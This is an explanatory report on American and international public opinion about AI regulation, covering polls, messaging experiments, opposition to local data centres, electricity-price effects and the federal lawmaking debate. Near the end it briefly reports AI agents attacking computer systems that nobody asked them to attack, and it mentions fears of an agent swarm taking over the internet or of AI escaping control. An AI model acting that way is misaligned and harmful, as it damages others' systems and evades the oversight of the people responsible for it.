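The real effect is probably smaller. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say the government has done too little (77% compared with 53%) and to say AI is bad for them personally, so party loyalty could explain part of the pattern. Opinions about regulation might also shape opinions about AI. Someone who thinks nobody is supervising AI companies may expect AI to go badly for that reason, and might become more optimistic if Congress passed a law.

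More surprisingly, 53% of the most optimistic group said the government had done about the right amount, which leaves at most 4% who said it had done too much, compared with 8% of the whole sample. So nearly everyone who thinks the government has done too much is in the other 93% of the public, and many of them may simply dislike regulation. The most optimistic group had only about 90 people, so its percentages are rough.

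A German phone survey from 2023 also suggests that politics matters a lot. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, modelled the relationships between 1,506 people's answers, including whether they expected AI to make life easier or improve health care. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's political leanings and on whether they thought the EU's planned AI law was strict enough. The second factor explains little, because people who call a law too weak are already saying that they want a stronger one.

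### Polls that mention a cost

Nearly everyone supports rules for AI when a pollster mentions no downside. In September 2026, 91% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was important for the country to set guardrails for AI. In Britain, 89% of people call independent regulation important, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*.

Mentioning a drawback barely reduces this support. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development, and 9% were opposed. About 34% of the sample expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Only 14% of the sample didn't support the standards, so at least 20% of the sample, or nearly three in five of the optimists, must have supported them.

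But slower development is a drawback only to someone who wants AI to develop quickly. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. Most of the sample probably saw slower development as another reason to support the standards.

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a better test, because voters had to weigh stricter rules against something they care about. In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research found that most voters wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI. In April 2026, it asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between that lead and stricter rules, and a majority preferred the rules, even if China might get ahead. The firm names no outside sponsor for either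 survey.

Other polls come from organisations that want more regulation. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. In its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% chose mandatory safety standards and 8% chose no regulation. The standards were meant to stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative left all responsibility with users. Few people would choose that alternative, however much they liked AI. Across eight ways of asking about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%, so wording alone can change the result by 19 points. But Annenberg and Quinnipiac, both run by universities, also find large majorities for regulation, so the sponsor's interests can't explain them.

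None of these polls asked people to give up a benefit of their own, though a British survey may have come closer. *UK Compass* reports majorities of at least three to one for regulation on its four clearest trade-offs, but opinion was close to evenly divided on digital identity and on sharing health service data. Both offer people something specific, such as better care, so a concrete benefit may offset some of their caution. But both also involve trusting the government with personal information, which is a different question from trusting an AI company.

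### Safety against innovation in seven countries

In a poll, people can favour safety and progress at the same time. A conjoint experiment makes this harder because people must choose between proposals whose features vary randomly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran one for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

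Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, relied on either the government or technology companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. Before choosing, people read a balanced account of AI's possible benefits and harms in the workplace, policing or warfare.

People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, roughly 56% of the time versus 44%. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features, but much narrower than one might expect from the polls. In many pairs both proposals had the same aim, but even when the aims differed, the safety-first proposal probably won only about six times in ten.

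The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. This fits the third premise as far as risk is concerned. Lundgren and Tallberg don't report the same comparison between people who see large benefits and people who see small ones, although two of their other results give indirect evidence.

Agreement that AI needs regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Most people in China also told Ipsos that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, so seeing benefits doesn't seem to have turned people there against regulation. But China was the only one of the seven countries without a statistically clear preference for safety over innovation.

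Similarly, richer and better-educated people were more likely than others to say AI needs regulation, even though in the United States they are also more positive about AI. But people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation by a smaller margin than everyone else.

In both cases, people who probably see more benefit in AI want regulation as much as others do, but are less willing to sacrifice innovation for it. Comparisons between countries and classes can't establish the cause. Chinese respondents, for example, may think regulation helps an industry grow.

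### What happens when people read about benefits

Experiments can separate the effect of seeing benefits from other differences between optimists and everyone else. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read either no statement or one of three invented political statements about AI and automation (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one said both outcomes were possible.

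Of the people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. The balanced statement's effect is almost exactly the sum of the other two (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1). People who read about both benefits and harms took the benefits into account, but they were still more likely to want intervention than people who read nothing.

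"Intervention" is a vague word that can include helping AI companies. The optimistic statement, which included a promise of policies to promote AI, made people 3.3 points more likely to favour tax credits for innovation. When people chose among specific policies, all three statements, even the optimistic one, seemed to slightly raise support for constraints on big technology companies. The evidence for that increase is borderline, but the missing-benefits argument implies the opposite effect.

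*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a paper from the IZA research institute in Bonn, tested a narrower benefit, energy savings. Of the 2,142 Americans in the experiment, some read that AI can save energy, some read that it consumes as much energy as whole countries, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive) and, on a similar scale, how likely they were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies.

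The positive message raised the rating of AI's environmental effect by 20.5 points, and the negative message lowered it by 29.4. Support for regulation changed about a fifth as much, falling by 4.2 points from an average of about 42 after the positive message and rising by 5.4 after the negative one.

Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.069). They also used a one-sided test, which detects only a change in the direction they predicted. Under the more common two-sided test, even the rise in support after the negative message would narrowly miss the usual standard of significance.

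A third experiment, in May 2024, used longer texts. About 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI, and some then read one of two mock news articles of roughly 400 words. One described AI's benefits for health, jobs, public safety and education, and the other its dangers in the same areas. On seven-point scales, the article about benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points but didn't clearly change how important people thought federal regulation was. The article about dangers lowered support for development by 0.67 points and raised the importance people gave to regulation by 0.21.

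| Experiment | Measure of support for rules | Effect of reading about benefits | Effect of reading about harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues, three countries | Share who want politicians to intervene | −2.6 points | +6.7 points |
| Brodeur and colleagues, United States | Scale from −100 to 100 | −4.2 (may be chance) | +5.4 |
| Mock news articles, United States | Scale from 1 to 7 | No clear change | +0.21 |

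Reading about benefits may lower support for regulation even though the third experiment didn't detect an effect. The article about dangers changed people's view of regulation by only about a third as much as it changed their support for development. If the article about benefits worked in the same way, it would have lowered the importance people gave to regulation by less than 0.08, which an experiment of this size would probably not have detected.

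So benefits may matter as much as harms once people are convinced of them, but articles about benefits may be less convincing. Perhaps people had already heard that AI might cure diseases, and learned more from the bad news. The researchers may also have written better articles about danger than about benefits. A single sentence changed opinions even less. In the earlier experiment behind *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 59% of people supported developing AI after reading a hopeful sentence, 55% after a frightening one and 58% after neither.

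Even the clearest effect of a positive message is small. In Battiston and colleagues' study, it lowered the share of people who wanted politicians to act from 64% to about 61%, which is still a majority. The effect would have to be more than five times as large to turn that majority into a minority.

### Wanting rules is different from wanting less AI

Many people who want rules for AI seem willing to have the technology too, which weakens the assumption in the third premise that support for regulation is a sign that people want less AI.

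The AI Policy Institute's poll shows this most directly, because it offered likely voters a ban as well as rules.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Most people preferred standards to a ban, but they preferred a ban to having neither. A question about local data centres produced a similar result: 57% supported a ban when the alternative was a data centre built under no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. A pollster who offered only the no-rules alternative would have counted some people who wanted rules as opponents of AI.

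People also distinguish between harms. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against blocking state AI laws. They found that 70% wanted major fines if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, but only 43% if it gave a student wrong answers. This gap suggests that these voters were not motivated only by a wish to punish AI companies.

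In the same survey, 38% of voters agreed and 18% disagreed with a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI will improve life enormously by speeding up science. Yet about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. It would be hard to talk people out of supporting liability by pointing to AI's benefits for science, because a company can look for new medicines and still pay for the harm its chatbot does.

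The experiments fit this distinction. The mock news article about benefits increased support for developing AI but did not clearly reduce support for regulating it. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the positive message raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, nearly four times as much as it lowered support for regulation. It also made people more willing to buy AI-enabled fridges. Learning about a benefit seems to make people want more of it, but they may see no reason for the company providing it to face fewer rules.

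In the invented example of a medical AI system, a public that saw all of the benefits would stop supporting a ban or a three-month test but would still support a one-month test. Real voters might respond similarly. The experiments with messages about benefits can't confirm this, because none of them compared support for a short safety test with support for a ban or a long pause.

### Which harms make people act

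Some AI safety campaigners are more interested in getting people to act on their opinions than in the opinions themselves. Their tests help show which fears a benefit of AI would have to overcome.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. People saw four messages at a time and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

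This method ranks messages against each other, but it can't show whether even the best one would make people act, because there was no control group and participants didn't have to do anything. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical reason to want the right answer, though they may also have been looking for an alternative to warnings about extinction.

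The research group Social Change Lab ran a stronger test in Britain, published in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scale seems to set the most effective harm at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean extinction moved only a seventh as many people.

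Social Change Lab said in its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that it wanted evidence AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Its finding that messages about extinction came last could disappoint many of them. Extinction also came last in the American test, so the finding doesn't depend on one country or one method. Messages about jobs did best in the United States but only moderately well in Britain, and the American test had no environmental messages.

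People can worry about a danger without acting on it. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Extinction may be hard to campaign on because people can't picture it, don't like thinking about death, or don't see what a petition would do about it. In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people get angry more easily about a company's water use than about a disaster that hasn't happened.

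Hope can also increase support for regulation, if people are hopeful about what regulation can do. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, researchers described catastrophic risks from AI in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. All three versions raised support for regulation, and the hopeful one raised it the most, partly by convincing people that regulation would work. The fearful version had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

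Good news about AI may still make people less politically active. Battiston and colleagues let every participant choose among three real petitions about AI, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign any petition. Roughly 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% signed on the petition website. Among those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Politicians who hear only from people who sign petitions would therefore hear much more support for protecting workers from AI than for promoting AI alone.

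In Social Change Lab's trial, by contrast, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. They had just read about harms, and signing may have taken less effort.

The harms that lead people to support regulation also limit how much visible benefits could reduce that support. A man who fears that AI will take his daughter's job may be glad that it found his cancer early and still want a law to protect her. A benefit that addressed this fear, such as AI helping her find better work, might do more to change his mind.

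### Reading about a benefit and having one

All of the experiments with positive messages gave people something to read. The missing-benefits argument is about people who benefit from AI themselves, which could have a very different effect from reading a positive message.

Experiencing a benefit of AI might be more persuasive than reading about one in a survey. A person who uses AI to finish a dreaded form in 20 minutes doesn't have to rely on a politician's claim that it is useful. They can also have that experience every week, whereas they may forget a survey statement by the next day. But they learn mostly about forms, while someone who reads that AI will improve medicine, jobs and schools learns something about the whole country.

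Using AI can also teach people about its dangers. In a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, those who knew more about what AI can do were more likely to want stronger regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg also found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI. Both findings are about knowledge of AI rather than benefit from it, but people who use AI a lot probably learn more about it, and this could offset some of the goodwill they feel from finding it useful.

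The same demonstration can look like a benefit to one person and a threat to another. A translator who watches a chatbot translate a contract in seconds can see that it would save her an afternoon and that her client might no longer need her. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a chatbot doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

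Surveys of people who already use AI can't show whether seeing its benefits lowers support for regulation, because people choose whether to use it. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) lists experience with a chatbot among the main factors associated with Americans' concern about AI, but people who chose to use a chatbot may already have felt differently about AI. Some research on regulation doesn't measure perceived benefits at all. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI down and banning some kinds of it.

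A trial at Cornell University deals a little more directly with jobs. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated idea in economics, and then measure their support for AI regulation, among other things. They registered the trial in June 2026 and have not posted any results. It could show whether an economic argument for AI's benefits changes support for regulation, but again no participant would receive a benefit.

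No study has yet given a random group of people a concrete benefit from AI and then asked how strictly they want governments to regulate it. Some researchers have given chatbots and training to randomly chosen workers to see whether the tools save time, and they could easily add this question. They should ask about several rules, including a short safety test, legal liability, a long pause and a ban, and repeat the questions months later. They should also ask how workers feel about their own jobs, since a tool that saves an hour a day could make them feel either more secure or easier to replace.

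Such a trial would have to be large if experiencing a real benefit lowered support for regulation no more than reading a paragraph about one did. Researchers would need about 5,400 people with the tool and as many without it to reliably detect a fall of 2.6 percentage points. If the fall were 10 points, fewer than 400 in each group would be enough.

A cheaper study could test what people would give up for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals mentioned innovation only in general terms, and few people know what they would lose if there were less of it. Researchers could instead use a conjoint experiment to vary the specific downside of each rule, so that one proposal delays a new cancer drug by six months and another makes a free chatbot cost $10 a month. If people rejected the rules that made something they wanted harder to get and supported the others, perceived benefits would affect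 the kind of regulation people support, even if they hardly change how many people support some regulation.

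## Data centres: local costs and distant benefits

A data centre has concrete drawbacks for its neighbours, while most of its benefits go to people elsewhere. A chatbot user in Boston and an investor in London can both gain from a data centre in rural Ohio. The people who live beside it get the construction traffic, the noise, the new power lines and possibly a higher electricity bill. They also have some power over it, because local councils and voters can often block its construction. Their decisions are therefore a practical test of the missing-benefits argument, whereas most surveys ask about rules that require no sacrifice from respondents.

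Gradient Flow describes one of the largest sites, a complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that takes a minute and 42 seconds to drive past at 70 miles per hour, which makes it about two miles long. Neighbours hear constant humming and whirring. Many people also worry about water use, though newer centres often recycle their cooling water and some may use less than a nearby golf course.

### How opinion turned

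In November 2025 Americans were still undecided about data centres. A Harvard researcher had YouGov ask 1,000 people about large projects in their area and scored the answers from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centres scored 0.51, below car factories (0.57) and warehouses (0.61) but well above petrochemical plants (0.37). According to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), 66% expected a data centre to raise electricity prices, but nearly as many expected it to create long-term jobs.

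Opposition then grew quickly. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed to new data centres in their area, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. By June and July, opposition had risen to 61% and support had fallen to 14% (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). In Politico's *Poll* (2026), opposition to data centres within three miles of people's homes rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, also in October, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own community.

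People may believe in the promised benefits without giving them much thought. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) asked 1,000 people what would be on their minds if someone proposed a data centre nearby. About 59% chose higher energy or water prices, while 27% chose jobs and 27% chose tax revenue.

### What data centres do to electricity bills

Most of the recent rise in American residential electricity rates was general inflation. Those rates rose 33% between 2019 and 2025, according to Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication. After adjusting for inflation, the average rate across all customers rose only 3%.

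A new data centre can lower other customers' rates. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and plants and sells a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). Its rate has to cover 10 cents of these fixed costs per kWh, plus 4 cents of fuel. If a data centre buys another 200 million kWh, the fixed costs fall to 8.3 cents per kWh. Even if fuel then costs 4.5 cents because the utility has to run less efficient plants, the rate drops from 14 cents to 12.8. But if the utility also has to spend an extra $50 million a year on new lines and plants, and charges all its customers for them, the rate rises to 17 cents.

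Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to find out which effect was larger between 2015 and 2024. They used the length of highway planned for each state in 1947 rather than directly comparing states with many and few data centres, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Developers also build near fibre-optic cables, which tend to run along highways. Once population and GDP are taken into account, the 1947 plan shouldn't affect today's electricity prices in other ways.

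They estimate that the growth of data centres from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's rate by 6%. However, they got that figure by applying an estimate for the whole decade to its last few years. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large, which implies a fall of about 3%. The link between highways and data centres was also fairly weak in their main analysis, and simpler comparisons within states showed almost no effect. The safest conclusion is that data centres didn't noticeably raise household rates nationally before 2025.

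Since then, data centres have raised costs in PJM, the electricity market that covers 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants years in advance to be available when demand peaks. According to Utility Dive, PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions to data centres. They accounted for $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction, including about $6.2 billion for data centres that Utility Dive says had not yet been built. Families could therefore pay for data centres that never open.

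Texas may face larger increases. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if, by 2030, developers built all 371 projects announced there. Household rates in the summer half of the year would rise by 1.64 cents per kWh, or by 0.92 cents if companies could build gas plants beside the data centres. Many of the projects will probably never be built, but that might limit the increase less than one would expect, because in the model a quarter of the new demand causes about 60% of the rise in wholesale prices.

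| Estimate | Change in household rate | Monthly change for a home using 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues: US, 2019–2024 | 3–6% lower | $5–$10 less on a $160 bill |
| PJM's monitor: January–July 2026, availability charges only | 1.05 cents per kWh higher | $10.50 more |
| Zhou and colleagues: Texas, 2030 | 1.64 cents per kWh higher | $16.40 more |
| The same, with gas plants beside the data centres | 0.92 cents per kWh higher | $9.20 more |

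The PJM row uses the monitor's wholesale figure, reported by Utility Dive (2026), and assumes that households pay all of it.

Other research also suggests that past electricity prices are a poor guide to future ones. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) finds that growing demand has been associated with lower prices nationally, but that proposed data centres are already raising prices in PJM. Goldman Sachs expects the AI building boom to raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and another 3% by 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

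So data centres did not cause most of the 33% rise, but they may well raise bills from now on. Some people exaggerate the danger. The blogger Andy Masley traces a widely repeated claim that data centres raised bills by 267% to a wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed.

### Jobs and tax revenue

Data centres bring jobs, mostly during construction. Gradient Flow estimates that a project may employ about 500 well-paid construction workers for two to six years, but far fewer permanent staff than a car factory of similar size. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds lasting gains in employment and in the number of local businesses. It also finds that house prices and water use increase, followed later by electricity prices. Higher house prices help homeowners but hurt renters.

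*Data centers and local economies in the age of AI* covers US counties from 1995 to 2020, according to a summary of the paper, so it can't show what today's much larger sites will do. Its results also conflict with Watten and colleagues' finding on electricity prices, perhaps because the two studies compare different areas and years. In another study, described by Fortune (2026), local wages rose more when a major technology company ran the data centre, and counties that attracted several data centres gained more than counties with only one.

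Tax revenue can be the largest local benefit. Gradient Flow reports that Microsoft expected to pay about $19.6 million in property taxes in 2026 in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, or about $700 for each of the village's roughly 28,000 residents. But residents may receive it as a repaired school roof or a tax rise that never happens, and few would connect either with AI. Not every town gets this much, because many states have offered data centres tax breaks. Site Selection (2026), a business magazine, reports that Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma are reconsidering theirs.

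Past disappointments also make promises harder to believe. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn promised Wisconsin 13,000 jobs in return for large public subsidies but created closer to 1,000.

### Wilmington votes no

In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents who objected collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, so by election day voters no longer had an offer of jobs or tax revenue from that developer, but the rezoned land would still have been open to other developers. About 80% voted to overturn each rezoning, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026).

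Voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres that day, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Its median share of the vote was 77%. These places weren't typical, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. But national exit polls found about the same level of opposition to a local data centre, and in the CBS News poll 62% of Republicans were opposed.

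Voters opposed data centres more when they could picture them clearly. Support for restrictions averaged 79% in votes on specific projects, but only 51% in votes on general planning rules that didn't mention data centres. In Perry, Ohio, 87% backed a measure that would still allow large data centres but require them to post a bond before getting a tax break.

It's less clear how much data centres mattered in the elections for Congress. Lundry describes an experiment by the polling firm TrueDot, in a survey that OpenAI paid for. TrueDot asked half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. Just 3% of the full sample called data centres their most important issue. Low salience isn't a problem in a local ballot measure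 on data centres, because voters are deciding only that issue.

Governments have also paused construction without a public vote. More than 100 communities had passed moratoriums by the spring of 2026, Site Selection reports, and New York and Texas later stopped issuing permits for large data centres. A local pause protects the neighbours but may do little to slow AI, because developers can build elsewhere. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March, would stop construction of large AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the environment.

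### Offers to the neighbours

In March 2026, seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to protect households from higher bills caused by data centres. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a think tank, 56% of voters supported the pledge, but 61% wanted Congress to make it binding and only 15% thought a voluntary promise was enough.

Voters are right to want more than a promise. PJM's market monitor says the companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, because data centres and households buy from the same auction. In the Texas model, only 32% of the increase in household rates comes from building power lines, so a company that paid for every new line could still leave its neighbours with about two-thirds of the increase. A stronger guarantee would also have to cover the power, for instance by making data centres contract for new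 power plants of their own. Oregon has gone further than most states by passing a law that makes large sites pay their own share of costs. Its biggest utility has raised data centres' bills by 30%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*.

Other developers have offered cash. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer of a project linked to Amazon proposed paying residents $10,000 each, and residents compared the offer to a bribe. President Trump endorsed the general idea in October, calling it a "dividend". Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports a poll of 2,500 voters that month, in which a majority said no amount of money would make them accept a data centre nearby. Among those who named a price, the median was around $10,000.

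Support looked easier to buy in an earlier survey. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, asked 2,642 people who didn't already support a local data centre what tax rebate would win them over. The median was also $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. Unlike the later poll, the Virginia survey described a rebate for every resident, negotiated with the local government, which may sound less like a bribe than cash from a developer does. It also took place in June, before opposition peaked.

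Either way, $10,000 is much more than a data centre is likely to add to a household's bills. It would cover the increase in the Texas model for about 50 years. People who refuse it must fear a much larger increase, object to something else, or not want anyone to buy their consent. $10,000 is also far more than a data centre's taxes usually provide per resident. Mount Pleasant would need 14 years of Microsoft's property taxes, at $700 per resident a year, to give everyone that amount.

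Richer people also want more compensation. In the Virginia survey, the median price was $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 and $50,000 for those earning over $150,000. A developer who offered everyone the same amount would therefore win over poorer residents first, and might find it cheapest to build where people most need the money.

Some evidence suggests that guarantees work better than cash. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, far fewer people wanted to ban local data centres when the alternative came with safeguards. But developers would have to convince people that the safeguards will work, whereas a pollster can ask them to assume it. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, finds that Americans would support data centres only if their communities gained a lot and didn't bear the costs, and that they don't trust companies or governments to ensure this.

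### Is it really about AI?

People who oppose data centres mostly give local reasons. The Washington Times (2026) reports that when Gallup asked them why, 50% mentioned the use of resources such as water and power, 22% quality of life and 20% the cost of living, while 14% expressed negative views of AI. According to Masley, 13% raised specific concerns about AI, so at most 27% gave either of the two AI-related reasons.

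Masley argues that the backlash is mainly about the buildings. He points out that Americans like most of the companies behind the largest data centres and are happy to have Amazon's warehouses nearby. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has stronger evidence for the same conclusion. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months, while views of AI's effect on the country barely changed. Frequent AI users were much more positive about AI than people who never used it, but were almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% compared with 64%).

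Local harms don't easily explain why data centres are less popular than other industrial buildings. In an August 2026 poll for ITIF, a technology think tank, 46% opposed a data centre in their community, while 33% opposed a power plant and 23% opposed a warehouse. Few people would expect a data centre to be dirtier than a power plant. According to Masley, AI data centres also poll worse than ordinary ones, though he notes that people may expect them to be bigger.

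The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) asked each person about a data centre, a landfill, a warehouse or a nuclear plant, chosen at random. It concludes that people used the data centre to judge the AI industry but judged the other facilities on their own merits. This suggests that opinions of AI are tied to opinions of data centres in particular. But the experiment varied the facility, not how people felt about AI, so it can't show that dislike of AI caused opposition to data centres.

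Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) reports on a survey of 6,872 voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners. Attitudes to AI and big technology companies predicted opposition to new data centres better than living near a data centre did. But living near one isn't quite a measure of local grievances, because someone beside an existing data centre may have got used to it, while someone 50 miles away may have just heard about a new one and fear a higher electricity bill.

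Both explanations are probably partly right. News about bills, water and noise best explains why opposition rose so fast, since opinions of AI hardly changed. Distrust of AI may explain why people were so ready to believe the worst claims about data centres, and why so few thought they were worth the trouble. This distrust may also have begun to matter more as people learned what the data centres were for.

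The opposition of frequent AI users to data centres is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the missing-benefits argument. Many of them already benefit from AI in concrete ways, but they would keep those benefits if the company built its data centre in another state. More useful chatbots are therefore unlikely to win them over. They would need a benefit that depends on the data centre being nearby, such as a discount on their electricity bill for as long as it operates.

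## How risks and benefits are argued in lawmaking

Voters can stop a data centre in their own town, but only governments can set rules for the AI models that run there. By December 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies had asked for limits on their own work and most voters wanted more regulation, but Congress had passed no law to slow the development of powerful AI. The main participants in the debate disagree about how dangerous AI is, and they also count different benefits and harms.

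### The race with China

The Trump administration focuses mostly on what the United States would lose by slowing down. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. President Trump also warns of losing the lead to China. On September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower AI development within a nine-hour span (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that the government could set guardrails but didn't name any. He also considers himself a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

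If the feared disasters won't happen, any delay is a pure loss. But Trump could defend going ahead without calling the danger a hoax. In Jones's models, fast growth can justify some risk of extinction, so a president could admit to a small risk and still want to win the AI race, though he would then have to say how small he thinks the risk is.

The argument about China is that regulation might let an authoritarian government get the most powerful AI first. This is harder to dismiss, because an American rule can't slow a Chinese lab. But the argument doesn't cover harms that don't depend on who is ahead, since an American system that escaped its developers' control could do as much damage as a Chinese one.

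David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Anthropic's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He says large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him at more length in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. His worry about who pays is reasonable, but Anthropic's plan covers frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, and few small businesses train those. His objection would apply mainly if legislators wrote the rules too broadly.

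In September, Sacks told the labs to stop pretending they needed permission to slow down, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. He is right that any company can slow down by itself, but it would lose customers to companies that didn't, which is why the labs want a law that binds all of them.

### A speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also lists large harms, including loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption.

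Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies should slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but he says an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

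In November he proposed a law under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Companies would also have to assess the risks of models they use only internally, and admit outside evaluators similar to bank examiners. A government agency could stop a company from training a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes that power as close to a licence to train and notes that it received less attention than the waiting period.

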